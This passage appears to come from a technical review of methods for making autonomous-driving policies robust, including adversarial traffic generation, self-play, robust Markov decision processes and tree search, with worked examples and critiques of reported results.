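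where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1 and the temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly the adversary favours harmful trajectories. Suppose that the other car has three options and that the temperature is 5:

| Other car's manoeuvre | Prior | Ego return | Prior × exp(−return/5) | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its lane | 0.90 | 10 | 0.122 | 0.52 |
| Merges into a small gap | 0.09 | 4 | 0.040 | 0.17 |
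| Cuts in and brakes | 0.01 | −10 | 0.074 | 0.31 |

The products add up to 0.236, and dividing each by this sum gives the last column. The dangerous cut-in becomes 31 times as frequent, while more than half of the training scenes remain ordinary. The ego vehicle's average return falls from 9.26 to about 2.7.

The formula comes from an optimisation problem that limits how far the adversary may depart from normal traffic, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0.90 in the example. A tighter limit corresponds to a higher temperature. At a temperature of 50, the probabilities are 0.89, 0.10 and 0.015, close to those in normal traffic. At a temperature of 1, the cut-in makes up more than 99.99% of the scenes.

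The prior also limits absurd attacks. A manoeuvre with a prior of zero keeps a probability of zero, however harmful it is. If the cut-in had a prior of one in a million, it would still appear in fewer than 1 in 20,000 scenes at a temperature of 5.

ADV-0 departs from this formula in practice. Its generator proposes a limited number of candidate trajectories, and the selection step weights them by $\exp(-\hat J/\tau)$ alone, where $\hat J$ is an estimate of the ego return. The prior then affects the choice only through the candidates proposed. If the generator proposed each of the three manoeuvres once, the selection step would choose the cut-in 93% of the time instead of 31%.

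The best temperature in the experiments was 0.1. At 5.0 the adversary was too weak to expose the policy's weaknesses consistently, and at temperatures close to zero it seems to have overwhelmed the policy early in training. The researchers describe 0.1 as moderate, but it is severe if the estimates are on the same scale as the returns they report, which are mostly between 35 and 55. A one-point difference in return would then change the odds between two candidates by a factor of about 22,000, so the adversary would nearly always choose the worst candidate.

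Simulating the ego vehicle's response to every candidate attack would take too long, so ADV-0 stores the vehicle's most recent paths in the same scene and calculates geometrically how each candidate would interfere with them. These estimates ranked candidates in roughly the same order as full simulations, with a rank correlation of 0.77. The stored paths cannot swerve or brake in response to a new attack, so the adversary used in training is somewhat weaker than the strongest one available. Against a policy that could react, attacks chosen by the estimate reduced the policy's return to 29.9, while those chosen by full simulation reduced it to 27.6.

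### Learning from pairs of trajectories

Re-weighting can only choose among the trajectories that the generator proposes. As the driving policy improves, fewer of them cause trouble, so ADV-0 also trains the generator. It takes pairs of candidates for the same scene and labels the one with the lower estimated ego return as preferred. Pairs with nearly equal returns or nearly identical paths are left out. The generator $G_\psi$ then learns by minimising

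$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\tau\left[\log\frac{G_\psi(Y_w\mid X)}{G_{\mathrm{ref}}(Y_w\mid X)}-\log\frac{G_\psi(Y_l\mid X)}{G_{\mathrm{ref}}(Y_l\mid X)}\right]\right)$$

averaged over pairs. $Y_w$ is the preferred trajectory, $Y_l$ is the other one, $G_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the original generator, and $\sigma$ is the S-shaped logistic function, which converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. Minimising this loss makes harmful trajectories more likely, relative to the frozen copy, than harmless ones. The technique, direct preference optimization, comes from the training of language models.

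Comparing pairs of trajectories is enough because the constant $Z$, which is impossible to calculate over all conceivable trajectories, cancels out. In the worked example, the new probabilities make the expression inside $\sigma$ for the cut-in and the lane-keeping car 5 × [ln(0.31/0.01) − ln(0.52/0.90)], or about 20, which equals the difference between their returns of 10 and −10. The result matches the theoretical formula only if preferences are random, with odds that depend on the difference in return. But ADV-0 always prefers the more harmful trajectory, so its generator learns the order of the candidates more reliably than their exact probabilities.

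The update raised the share of generated scenes with a critically short time to collision from 54% to 69%, and the share from rare types of trajectory from 14% to 25%. A training run took 5.9 hours on two graphics processors, compared with 4.0 hours for CAT.

### Results on attacks the policy had not met

The researchers took traffic scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a public collection of recorded driving, and ran them in the simulator MetaDrive. They trained policies with six reinforcement learning algorithms, five times each, and tested every policy in recorded traffic and under four kinds of attack. One attack came from SAGE, a scenario generator that none of the compared methods had used in training. The average collision rates, in per cent, were:

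| Training traffic | Recorded | ADV-0 | CAT | SAGE | Heuristic | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADV-0 | 15.9 | 28.9 | 27.1 | 26.3 | 21.7 | 24.0 |
| ADV-0, fixed generator | 16.7 | 31.7 | 29.9 | 27.0 | 23.9 | 25.8 |
| CAT | 18.3 | 33.2 | 31.3 | 30.7 | 26.1 | 27.9 |
| Heuristic attack | 20.1 | 33.1 | 31.1 | 31.2 | 27.9 | 28.7 |
| Recorded traffic only | 20.9 | 37.4 | 36.8 | 33.9 | 31.0 | 32.0 |

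Policies trained with ADV-0 had the lowest collision rate in every column, including SAGE's. They also covered more of their routes, averaging 71.0%, compared with 67.6% for CAT and 64.4% for policies trained only on recorded traffic. On these averages, robustness did not make ordinary driving worse.

The results varied by algorithm. Updating the generator reduced the collision rate by 1.8 percentage points on average across the six algorithms, but more than half of this gain came from TD3, whose rate fell from 31.4% to 25.5%. With GRPO, the rate fell only from 23.7% to 23.5%. In recorded traffic, TD3 collided more often after training with the full version of ADV-0 (18.7%) than after training with CAT (16.0%).

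All of these policies drive poorly. Even the best average in the table is a collision in about one of every six recorded scenes without any attack. A policy this weak may improve simply because it gets more varied practice, and the results do not show whether hostile traffic would help an already competent policy.

A further test used dangerous scenes that occurred naturally in the Waymo recordings, such as those with a time to collision below 0.4 seconds. When the surrounding cars could react, policies trained with ADV-0 had near misses in 63% of scenes, compared with 83% for CAT and 90% for training on recorded traffic. This is better evidence about real danger than a test against another program's attacks, although the driving was still simulated. The comparison omits collision rates, and a near miss counts only if no collision follows, so the lower near-miss rate is an improvement only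 if collisions did not rise.

ADV-0 also improved two planners that had learned from recorded human driving. PlanTF's collision rate fell from 35.7% to 26.3%, and SMART's fell from 39.6% to 30.5%. Both planners made more progress along their routes, but their speeds deviated more from the 10 m/s target, which the researchers interpret as more cautious driving.

### A lower bound on real-world performance

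*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* also contains a theorem that connects training with the real world:

$$J(\pi_\theta,\mathcal{P}_{\mathrm{real}})\ \ge\ J(\pi_\theta,\mathcal{P}_\psi)-\frac{\sqrt{2}\,\gamma V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_X\!\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G_\psi\,\Vert\,G_{\mathrm{ref}})\right]}.$$

The left side is the policy's expected return in real traffic. The right side is its return against the adversary, minus a penalty that grows as the adversary's traffic departs from the reference generator's. $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible absolute value of the return.

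The proof compares real and adversarial traffic one step at a time. If two kinds of traffic give nearly the same probabilities for the next state, the policy's expected future return is nearly the same in both. The proof adds up the differences over all future steps, which produces the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$, and then uses a standard inequality to express them through the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It depends on these assumptions:

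| Assumption | Can it be checked? |
|---|---|
| Rewards are bounded, so $V_{\max}$ is finite | Yes, from the reward formula |
| The policy's return against the adversary is known | Yes, in simulation, apart from sampling error |
| The divergence between the two generators is known | Yes, by estimating it from their probabilities |
| The reference generator reproduces real traffic | Partly: other recordings can test common behaviour, but contain few rare events |
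| Real scenes have the same mix of maps and starting situations as the training data | Partly, with recordings from the roads where the car will drive |
| Other vehicles' trajectories depend on the initial scene and not on what the ego vehicle does later | Yes, and it is false wherever drivers react to each other |
| The simulator predicts correctly what follows from the ego vehicle's action and the other trajectories | Only with a physical vehicle |

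The fourth assumption matters most for rare events. The researchers write that the theorem covers any real traffic close enough to the prior, including its long tail. But the proof replaces real traffic with the reference generator's traffic, and the formula lacks the second penalty it would need if the two differ. A collection of only dangerous scenes is very different from average traffic, so that penalty would be large for the rare events the guarantee is supposed to cover.

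Even the penalty the formula includes is too large to be useful, like the one in the bound for false readings. With a discount factor of 0.99, it is 140 × $V_{\max}$ × the square root of the divergence, or about 133 times the largest possible return in the three-manoeuvre example. Returns can differ by at most twice $V_{\max}$, so the bound is informative only if the divergence is below about 0.0002. A related theorem about safety costs, which the researchers call a formal safety certificate, has the same problem.

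The bound also does not favour adversarial training. It holds for any policy and any generator, and its penalty is zero when the adversary's traffic is the same as the reference traffic, so on its own it would be a reason to train in ordinary traffic. The case for ADV-0 therefore depends on the experiments.

### Scenes that no driver could survive

A worst-case adversary can find scenes that the ego vehicle cannot escape, such as a car in the next lane swerving into its side. Mei and colleagues point out that realistic traffic does not solve this problem, because a plausible movement by the other car can still leave the ego vehicle no way out. If every action ends in a crash, the policy learns nothing about which action is better, and it may even learn to drive timidly everywhere.

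ADV-0 keeps its traffic close to the prior but does not check whether a scene has a solution. Mei and colleagues add this check in AlignADV. They run a rule-based expert driver through each generated scene, with advance knowledge of how every other vehicle will move. A scene counts as solvable if the expert avoids a collision and completes at least 85% of the route. AlignADV then trains the generator on pairs of trajectories, as ADV-0 does, but prefers the one whose scene is solvable.

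Before this training, 606 of about 15,300 candidate trajectories (4%) were unsolvable. Afterwards there were 20. The average minimum time to collision was 0.58 seconds both before and after, so the remaining scenes came just as close to a collision on average.

The expert is an imperfect test of whether a scene can be solved. It brakes, and it accelerates away from a car approaching from behind, but it steers only to follow the lane, so a scene that a driver could survive by swerving may count as unsolvable. Conversely, the expert may solve a scene only because it has advance information about what the other car will do, which no real driver has. The pass-or-fail criterion also discards scenes in which a good driver could not avoid the crash but could make it less severe.

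AlignADV's second component chooses which scenes to practise. A separate network predicts the current policy's chance of success in each scene, and training draws the scenes with low predicted success more often. In tests with TD3 on 98 Waymo scenes, collision rates developed as follows:

| Training method | Recorded traffic | Adversarial traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic only | 18.65% | 40.31% |
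| CAT | 15.95% | 35.77% |
| Solvable scenes, chosen at random | 14.79% | 33.27% |
| Solvable scenes, chosen by predicted difficulty | 11.80% | 31.37% |

Removing unsolvable scenes lowered the collision rate in recorded traffic by 1.16 percentage points compared with CAT, which is about one scene out of 98 and less than the variation between training runs. Choosing scenes by predicted difficulty lowered it by a further 2.99 points. Most of the improvement in recorded traffic therefore came from better scheduling, although the objection to unsolvable scenes is reasonable. The full method also reached a collision rate below 16% in recorded traffic after about 564,000 training steps, 40.6% fewer than CAT needed.

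AlignADV and ADV-0 share authors, including Wei Ma and Jian Sun, but neither study compares the two methods. Both report a collision rate of about 16% for CAT with TD3 in recorded traffic, which suggests similar test conditions. Also with TD3 in recorded traffic, the rate is 11.8% for AlignADV and 18.7% for ADV-0. Only a test on the same scenes could show whether this difference is real.

### Self-play at large scale

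Self-play uses the same policy to drive every car in the simulator, so it needs no designed attacker. Each copy has to cope with the others, which at first drive badly and get in its way. As the policy improves, so does the surrounding traffic, and dangerous situations arise from ordinary conflicts over space, such as two cars reaching a gap at the same time.

The best-known example of self-play for driving is GIGAFLOW, which Marco Cusumano-Towner, David Hafner and colleagues at Apple presented in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* in 2025. Their simulator generates 42 years of driving experience per hour on a single machine with eight graphics processors, and the policy drove 1.6 billion km in training. GIGAFLOW relies on this volume to produce rare events, whereas adversarial methods try to make each hour of training more useful. An AlignADV training run lasts at most one million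 steps at ten steps per second, or about 28 hours of simulated driving.

In self-play, the copies may develop habits that work only among themselves. If every copy always yields to traffic from the left, for example, none of them learns to deal with a driver who does not. GIGAFLOW counters this by varying the weights in each car's reward, such as the collision penalty, so that one network produces drivers with different styles. The Apple researchers also tested the policy in recorded scenes with human drivers. It outperformed the previous best methods on three benchmarks, although it had never trained on human driving data.

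In simulation, the policy averaged 17.5 years of continuous driving between incidents. This figure applies to simulated traffic, vehicles and sensors, so it cannot be converted into an accident rate on real roads. The Apple team did not test the policy on a real vehicle.

### Rewarding cars for confusing their neighbours

*Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* (Marvi, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) brings a mild form of adversary back into self-play. Its method, UncArms, comes from Mercedes-Benz and the University of Freiburg. In each training scene with 32 road users, half drive normally and the other half earn an extra reward for confusing their neighbours. All of them use the same network, and an input number sets each one's role.

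To measure confusion, UncArms runs the network five times on the same input with random parts switched off. If the five results disagree, the network has probably had little experience of the situation. This lack of knowledge is called epistemic uncertainty. With $U_j(t)$ for the uncertainty of car $j$ at step $t$, the extra reward for car $i$ is

$$R_i=\frac{1}{3}\sum_{j\in N_i}\left[U_j(t)-U_j(t-1)\right],$$

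where $N_i$ contains its three nearest neighbours. A car earns this reward only while its neighbours become more uncertain. If the reward depended on the level of uncertainty, a car could collect it by staying close to a neighbour that was already confused.

The signal does find difficult situations. In a test on 10,000 Waymo scenes, 15.0% of the most uncertain tenth of cars collided, left the road or failed to finish, compared with 1.0% of the least uncertain tenth.

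Training lasted 1.5 billion steps and took about nine hours on one graphics processor. For the first half, all cars simply learned to drive. After training, every car took the normal role. Marvi and colleagues compared the result with plain self-play on the Waymo data and on two data sets that neither policy had trained on, nuPlan and Argoverse 2:

| Data set | Score, plain self-play | Score, UncArms | Collisions, plain self-play | Collisions, UncArms |
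|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 99.29% | 99.41% | 1.92% | 2.25% |
| nuPlan | 97.97% | 99.12% | 9.61% | 9.53% |
| Argoverse 2 | 78.03% | 82.39% | 9.66% | 9.84% |

UncArms scored better than plain self-play on all three data sets, and its lead was larger on the unfamiliar ones. But it collided more often on Waymo and about as often on the other two. Marvi and colleagues consider the score more informative than the collision rate, because a timid policy can avoid collisions by never reaching its goal. They attribute the extra collisions on Waymo to active but failed attempts to reach the goal.

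The scores are hard to interpret, however. Marvi and colleagues define the score as a success rate. On nuPlan, collisions occur in 9.53% of cases, so the success rate could be at most 90.47%, but the reported score is 99.12%. The two figures must be based on different definitions of a collision or different sets of drives. Until that is clear, the results are evidence of better goal-reaching on unfamiliar maps but not of fewer collisions.

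Further tests help to explain the higher scores. When the cars did not know which role they had, the Waymo score fell to 99.18%, slightly below plain self-play. Without the initial period of normal driving, it fell to 98.84%. Putting a quarter of the cars in the confusing role worked as well as putting half in it (99.40%), but three quarters reduced the score to 99.04%. A small amount of confusing traffic therefore seems to be enough if the policy has already learned to drive.

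The study also includes a policy labelled GIGAFLOW*, which scored 94.70% on Waymo. Marvi and colleagues built it as a small re-creation of GIGAFLOW's varied reward weights inside their own network, so its score is weak evidence about Apple's system.

The "zero-shot transfer" that Marvi and colleagues test on nuPlan and Argoverse 2 is from one set of recorded scenes to another, inside a simulator. They report no test on a real vehicle. Their reward contains no traffic rules, and they acknowledge that the trained policy does not necessarily keep to its lane or follow right-of-way rules.

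## Planning for the worst driver: robust Markov decision processes

Adversarial training searches for bad cases by trial and error and may miss the worst one. Robust MDP methods define a set of possible traffic behaviours, called the uncertainty set, and calculate a policy's worst expected return over that set. If the real transition probabilities belong to the set, the policy's expected return on the road is at least the calculated value. It is difficult to choose the set, solve the problem for realistic traffic, and avoid a policy so cautious that the car hardly moves.

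### A merging decision

Suppose that the ego vehicle is on an on-ramp and can merge in front of another car. Merging earns 10 points if the other driver yields and −100 if not, because both cars then have to brake hard. Waiting for a later gap earns 2 points for certain. If $p$ is the probability that the driver does not yield, merging is worth

$$10(1-p)-100p = 10-110p.$$

At a probability of 5%, merging is worth 4.5 points, so an ordinary planner merges. If the uncertainty set runs from 0 to 10%, the worst case is 10%, where merging is worth −1 point, so the robust planner waits. The better choice changes from merging to waiting at a probability of 8/110, or about 7.3%.

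The upper end of the set usually comes from data. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the frequency $\hat p$ observed in $n$ independent encounters is far from the true probability:

$$\Pr\left(|\hat p-p|\ge t\right)\le 2e^{-2nt^2}.$$

For 95% confidence, the right side must be 0.05, which gives $n=\ln(40)/(2t^2)$. A margin of 5 percentage points therefore requires 738 encounters. If 5% of the observed drivers refused to yield, the margin must shrink to 2.3 points for the set to end where the choice changes, which requires about 3,570 encounters.

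Part of this caution comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any true probability and so gives a looser limit than necessary when refusals are rare. The Wilson score interval, an approximation that takes the size of the estimate into account, needs only about 500 encounters. With the same 1,000 recordings, Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper limit of 9.3%, so the car waits, while the Wilson interval gives 6.5%, so the car merges. Neither calculation helps if the recordings come from a city where people drive differently.

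### The robust Bellman equation

A drive consists of many such decisions, and each one affects the situations that follow. The planner therefore needs a value $V^*(s)$ for every state, the highest expected return it can guarantee from there. Shazman, Lev-Yehudi and colleagues (2025), in *Online Robust Planning under Model Uncertainty*, write the robust Bellman equation as

$$V^*(s)=\max_a\left[r(s,a)+\gamma\min_{P\in\mathcal{P}_{s,a}}\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P}\left[V^*(s')\right]\right].$$

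The reward for action $a$ is $r(s,a)$, and $\mathcal{P}_{s,a}$ contains the permitted probability distributions over the next state $s'$. The inner minimum is taken over these distributions to find the worst case for each action, and the planner chooses the action whose worst case is best. A small, finite problem can be solved by starting with a value of zero in every state and applying the right-hand side repeatedly until the values converge.

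Shazman and colleagues use a common type of set, which contains every distribution within a total variation distance $\rho$ of an estimate. The worst distribution in the set moves probability $\rho$ from the best next states to the worst one. In the merging example, $\rho$ is 0.05, so 5 percentage points move from "yields" to "does not yield".

This type of set can include physically impossible events. Unless the designer rules it out, the worst next state may be a crash, even on an empty road. With $\rho=0.05$ and ten decisions a second, the worst-case chance of crashing within one second would then be 40%, whatever the car did. A useful set for driving must therefore exclude states that vehicles cannot reach in one step.

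### Separate worst cases for every state

The robust Bellman equation requires a rectangular set, in which nature, the imaginary opponent, picks the worst case for each state and action independently. Suilen and colleagues distinguish this (s,a)-rectangularity from s-rectangularity, in which nature's choices can be linked across actions in the same state but not across states.

In *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, Ou and Bi (2024) relate the distinction to what nature can observe. With an (s,a)-rectangular set, nature sees the planner's action before it picks the probabilities, whereas with an s-rectangular set it must pick them before seeing the action. Suppose the ego vehicle can merge ahead of another car or behind it, and its driver will either speed up, which spoils merging ahead, or brake, which spoils merging behind. Nature can spoil either manoeuvre if it sees the choice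 first, but if it has to commit first, the ego vehicle can toss a coin and succeed at least half the time. The best policy for an s-rectangular set may therefore be randomised.

A real driver's behaviour in one state is related to their behaviour in the next, and a planner that ignores this can be too pessimistic. Suppose a trip has two manoeuvres near the same driver, each scored like the merge. The first goes wrong if the driver tends to speed up, and the second if the driver tends to brake. We know from the data that the two failure probabilities add up to 10%, but not how large each one is.

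A rectangular set allows the probability to be 10% for both manoeuvres at once. Each manoeuvre is then worth −1 point in the worst case, so the planner waits twice, for 4 points. But the two probabilities must add up to 10%. However that 10% is split, attempting both manoeuvres is worth 20 − 110 × 0.10 = 9 points, so a planner that accounted for this constraint would attempt both.

General sets can express such links, but solving them is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large problem in a manageable time. Ou and Bi prove this by turning a logic puzzle into a planning problem. Each clause of a logical formula becomes a state, and each variable in it becomes a possible next state. A variable must have the same truth value in every clause, so nature's choices are linked. A fast method for all linked sets would therefore also solve the puzzle, which has no known fast solution.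 The puzzle would be easy if a variable could take a different value in each clause, as a rectangular set allows.

Goyal and Grand-Clement (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, note that links make even finding the worst case for a fixed policy intractable with general uncertainty sets. They propose a compromise in which every transition distribution is a fixed mixture of a few shared distributions, called factors. Each factor can vary separately, but changing one affects every state that uses it. In traffic, one factor could describe aggressive drivers, so making them more dangerous on the on-ramp would also make them more dangerous at the exit.

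Goyal and Grand-Clement show how to compute the best policy for such sets efficiently. In their numerical examples, this policy had a better worst case than the policy for an s-rectangular set and also did better when the estimated probabilities were correct. However, the designer has to know the mixing weights, which for traffic would also have to be estimated.

### Never merging, and learning who yields

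Suppose the ego vehicle meets the same kind of gap on every trip, and its decision does not affect the next trip. Because the state and the uncertainty set stay the same, a robust planner with a 10% upper limit never merges. Over 100 trips it earns 200 points. If the true probability is 5%, an ordinary planner earns 450 on average, though with about five hard-braking incidents. The robust planner also collects no data on how drivers respond to a merge, so its uncertainty set may never shrink.

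Information about the individual driver would change the decision. Suppose that four in five drivers are cooperative and refuse to yield 1% of the time, while the rest are aggressive and refuse 21% of the time, so the average is still 5%. With a margin of 5 percentage points, the worst-case refusal rate for a cooperative driver is 6%. Merging is then worth 3.4 points, so the robust planner merges. It waits when the driver is aggressive. If it can always tell the two types apart, it earns an average of 7.5 points per trip, more than the ordinary planner, which treats every driver alike.

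The ego vehicle cannot see another driver's type, but it can infer it, for example from whether the driver slows down when the ego vehicle signals. *Situation-Aware Interactive MPC Switching for Autonomous Driving* (2025) compares several controllers for ramp merging. The robust controller makes one plan for the other car's worst behaviour. It does not account for how the other driver reacts or for what a small test movement could reveal. Branching controllers make separate plans for several possible futures, and the more advanced ones also model how the other driver reacts to the ego vehicle.

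### Cruise control with a shrinking set

*Learning-Based Risk-Averse Model Predictive Control for Adaptive Cruise Control* (Schuurmans, Katriniok and colleagues at KU Leuven and Ford, 2020) presents a cruise controller whose uncertainty set shrinks as it observes the car in front. The controller models the lead driver as switching between four modes, such as accelerating or braking hard. It is given a description of what happens in each mode, but has to learn the probabilities of switching between them.

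For each mode $j$, the set contains every distribution whose absolute differences from the observed frequencies add up to at most

$$r_j\approx\frac{3.83}{\sqrt{n_j}}+\frac{10.53}{n_j^{3/4}}.$$

Here $n_j$ is the number of observed transitions from that mode, and the two constants follow from the four modes and the 95% confidence level used in the experiments. With fewer than 20 observations, $r_j$ is larger than 2. The sum of the differences can never exceed 2, so the set then contains every possible distribution. $r_j$ falls to about 0.72 after 100 observations and 0.07 after 5,000.

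The controller uses model predictive control. Every half second, it plans a few steps ahead and carries out only the first action. It chooses actions to keep the car near a desired speed with little acceleration or braking, assuming the worst distribution in the set, and it limits the probability that the gap closes. Each plan must also end in a state from which the car can stay safe whatever the lead driver does. This condition depends on the assumed physics of the two cars, not on the estimated probabilities. It guarantees that a car with a permissible plan now will also have one at the next step.

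Schuurmans and colleagues compared this learning controller with a stochastic one, which treated the observed frequencies as exact, and a fully robust one, which allowed any probabilities. In 100 simulated 25-second drives without earlier data, the learning controller behaved just like the fully robust one, and the stochastic controller achieved low costs more often than either. After 5,000 observed transitions, the learning controller's costs closely resembled the stochastic controller's.

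Another test made the lead car brake harshly once in each of 100 drives. With very little data, the stochastic controller failed at least once to find a permissible plan in 38% of the drives. It needed 5,000 observations to eliminate these failures, while the other two controllers always found a permissible plan. Failing to find a plan does not necessarily lead to a collision, and the study does not report a collision rate.

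The simulated drivers followed exactly the four-mode model that the controller assumed, and the controller received the current mode, both speeds and the gap without error. The braking was also unrealistic, since a car travelling at 20 m/s in the harshest mode slowed at 20 m/s², about twice what ordinary tyres can manage.

Planning five steps ahead with four modes means considering 1,024 possible futures, which took 0.45 seconds on average, nearly all of the half-second between decisions. The controller also accepts a new set only if it lies inside the old one, so if another driver with different habits pulls in front, the set may be too narrow for the limit on the probability of closing the gap to remain reliable.

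### A roundabout with unknown drivers

A year earlier, researchers at Inria and Renault gave up the robust Bellman equation to keep each driver consistent over time. In *Approximate Robust Control of Uncertain Dynamical Systems*, Leurent, Blanco and colleagues (2019) simulate a roundabout in which the ego vehicle can speed up, slow down, change lanes left or right, or carry on. The other cars follow standard formulas for keeping their distance and changing lanes, with parameters that vary between drivers. Each driver keeps the same parameters throughout, so the uncertainty set is not rectangular.

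Their first planner deals with unknown routes. It lists the directions the other cars can take at their next intersection and simulates each sequence of ego manoeuvres under every combination of these directions. It takes the lowest total reward across the combinations only at the end of each sequence.

Comparing the combinations earlier would give the wrong answer. Suppose that, after entering the roundabout, the ego vehicle should accelerate if another car leaves and brake if it stays. The planner has to fix the whole sequence in advance, so either choice may end badly. An earlier comparison would still make entering look safe, because each case has a good continuation.

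To save time, the planner extends the most promising sequence first. It calculates an upper bound for each sequence, which is its worst total so far plus the most that the remaining steps could add. With more computing time, the chosen manoeuvre approaches the best robust one.

The second planner handles known routes but unknown driving styles, which cannot all be listed because they vary continuously. It calculates an interval for each car's position and speed at every step and adds up the lowest rewards possible within those intervals. If the intervals contain everything the drivers might do, the sum is never higher than the true worst-case total. It can be much lower, because the lowest reward may come from a timid driver at one step and an aggressive one at the next.

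Leurent and colleagues ran 100 episodes per test. They compared the planners with an oracle, which knew how the other cars would behave, and a nominal planner, which picked one driver model from the set at random and trusted it:

| What is unknown | Planner | Worst return | Mean return ± standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Oracle | 9.83 | 10.84 ± 0.16 |
| Routes | Nominal | 2.09 | 8.85 ± 3.53 |
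| Routes | Robust | 8.99 | 10.78 ± 0.34 |
| Driving styles | Nominal | 1.99 | 9.95 ± 2.38 |
| Driving styles | Robust | 7.88 | 10.73 ± 0.61 |

The robust planners had far better worst-case returns than the nominal ones. Their average returns were also better, within about 0.1 points of the oracle's, so robustness barely reduced average performance here. But the nominal planner is a weak baseline because it relies entirely on one randomly guessed driver model. A planner that maximised the average return over all driver models would have been a harder test.

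The simulated drivers also came from the same set that the robust planners used, so the test could not show how the planners handle a real driver outside that set. The results include returns but no collision rates, and 100 episodes would include few of the events that occur once in a thousand drives.

### Robust tree search in 2025 and 2026

Later work on robust planning returned to random transitions and rectangular sets. It had stronger guarantees but simpler tests. Robust Sparse Sampling, by Shazman and colleagues, plans only for the current state. For each action, it samples several possible next states from an estimated model, then repeats the process from each of those states down to a fixed depth. It applies the worst-case calculation at every branching point.

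The resulting policy provably comes as close as desired to the best robust one, given enough samples and depth. The computing time does not depend on the total number of states, but it grows exponentially with the depth. With five possible actions and ten samples per action, a tree ten steps deep has about 10¹⁷ branches, and at ten decisions a second it would cover only one second of driving.

Neither of the two test problems involves driving. In Frozen Lake, an agent crosses an 8 × 8 grid and may slip into a hole. In CartPole, a cart balances a pole, and the state is described by four continuous numbers. In Frozen Lake, the robust planner scored 0.118 when the model error was largest, against 0.080 for ordinary sparse sampling. With the smallest model error, the scores were 0.177 and 0.172, a difference smaller than the sampling error. A planner with the correct model scored 0.249. In CartPole,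 the robust planner did worse than the ordinary one when there was little noise and better when there was a lot.

The planner knew the size of the model error and applied the worst-case calculation only where the model was wrong. A car would lack both advantages. The experiments also fall far short of the theorem's conditions. The frozen-lake test looked three steps ahead with 50 samples per action, but the theorem's formula requires about 250 million for the same depth and discount factor, with the smallest model error.

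*Scalable Robust MCTS with Anytime Deterministic Optimality Guarantees* (Massas and Indelman, October 2026) presents CAR-MCTS, a search method that calculates upper and lower bounds for each action while it runs. It tracks how much probability its partial tree covers. For the unexplored part, it uses the lowest possible reward for the lower bound and the highest for the upper bound. It discards an action whose upper bound is below another action's lower bound, and it stops when one action is certainly the best.

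Massas and Indelman also tested their method on Frozen Lake, where the largest grid had more than a million cells. Their method's decision time stayed at 5 to 6 milliseconds as the grid grew. Robust Power UCT, a competing robust method, slowed from 2.1 milliseconds to 11.6 seconds because its worst-case calculation covers the full state space. The comparison held the number of simulations fixed and measured speed and memory, not the quality of the decisions.

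A million states is still small for traffic. Car following has about 1.3 million if the planner divides a gap of up to 200 m into steps of 1 m and both cars' speeds, up to 40 m/s, into steps of 0.5 m/s. Adding the position and speed of one more car raises the total to about 20 billion. CAR-MCTS requires a finite number of states, although that number does not determine its computing time. Real positions and speeds are continuous, so each sampled state has probability zero, and the tree would never cover any of the probability.

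*Decision Making for Autonomous Driving in Interactive Merge Scenarios via Learning-based Prediction* (2023) describes the same obstacle for ordinary tree search. Because the search almost never reaches the same continuous state twice, the tree grows wide but stays one layer deep unless the planner limits the branching. A severe penalty for crashes makes this worse. In the merging example, if many next states were possible, then even if the planner knew their exact probabilities, the tree would have to include states making up about 98% of the total probability before its lower bound showed that merging was better than waiting.

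### Why uncertain transitions do not cover a misread sensor

A robust MDP assumes that the planner has the correct current state. Suppose that the sensor in the car-following problem always reads 3 m too long, so it reports a 3 m gap when the cars touch. At constant speeds, the reported gap falls from 35 to 30 to 25 m, while the true gap falls from 32 to 27 to 22 m. The readings change exactly as the traffic model predicts, so estimating transition probabilities from them would not reveal the error.

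The state-adversarial MDP does allow for false readings, but it keeps the transition probabilities fixed.

A partially observable MDP, or POMDP, adds the probability of each reading given the true state. The planner keeps a belief, which is a probability for every possible true state, and updates it with each new reading. *Hi-Drive* (2024) applies this to urban driving. Its planner samples possible traffic situations and builds a tree that branches over the car's actions and what it might observe afterwards, up to 9 seconds ahead. The plan has an action for each possible future observation, so the car can start cautiously and commit once it has learned more. But POMDP planning still treats the model's probabilities as exact.

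A robust POMDP would replace both the transition probabilities and the sensor probabilities with uncertainty sets. Suppose a camera reports slowing for 90% of drivers who will yield and for 20% of those who will not. If the prior probability of not yielding is 5%, a report of slowing reduces it to 1.2%, and merging is worth 8.7 points.

Suppose the prior could be as high as 10% and the camera could report slowing for up to 60% of the drivers who will not yield. In the worst case, the probability that the driver will not yield is 6.9% after the report, and merging is still worth 2.4 points, slightly more than waiting. If this error rate could exceed about 64%, the planner would wait.

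The hidden state needs a separate variable for a lasting sensor error. Otherwise the planner treats ten readings with the same bias as ten independent pieces of evidence and becomes confident in a false belief. The extra variable makes an already difficult problem larger, and Shazman and colleagues leave the extension to POMDPs for future work.

The sets also have to contain the true situation. *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* (2026) tests this with photographs from BDD100K, a driving data set. An image detector supplies a set of possible hazards ahead, to the left and to the right, and a decision rule picks the action with the smallest worst-case loss over that set. Actual losses started to rise once designers allowed more than about 3% of the sets to miss the true situation. A rule that also accounted for such misses remained stable.

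### Exact solutions and neural approximations

For finite problems with rectangular sets, computers can solve the robust Bellman equation to any desired accuracy. Suilen and colleagues mention two established programs that do this, PRISM and Storm. The other planners give weaker guarantees. Leurent's interval method calculates a lower bound, and Robust Sparse Sampling comes close to the best robust policy only with enough samples. All these guarantees depend on the uncertainty set being correct.

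Neural methods usually replace the table of values with a network and the exact minimum with a search for harmful traffic, as ADV-0 does. In the merging example, the worst case is −1 points if the probability of not yielding can reach 10%. If the adversary finds only cases up to 6%, the estimate would be 3.4 points. An exact robust value is a lower bound on the expected return for every member of the set, but the neural estimate may be too high to be one.

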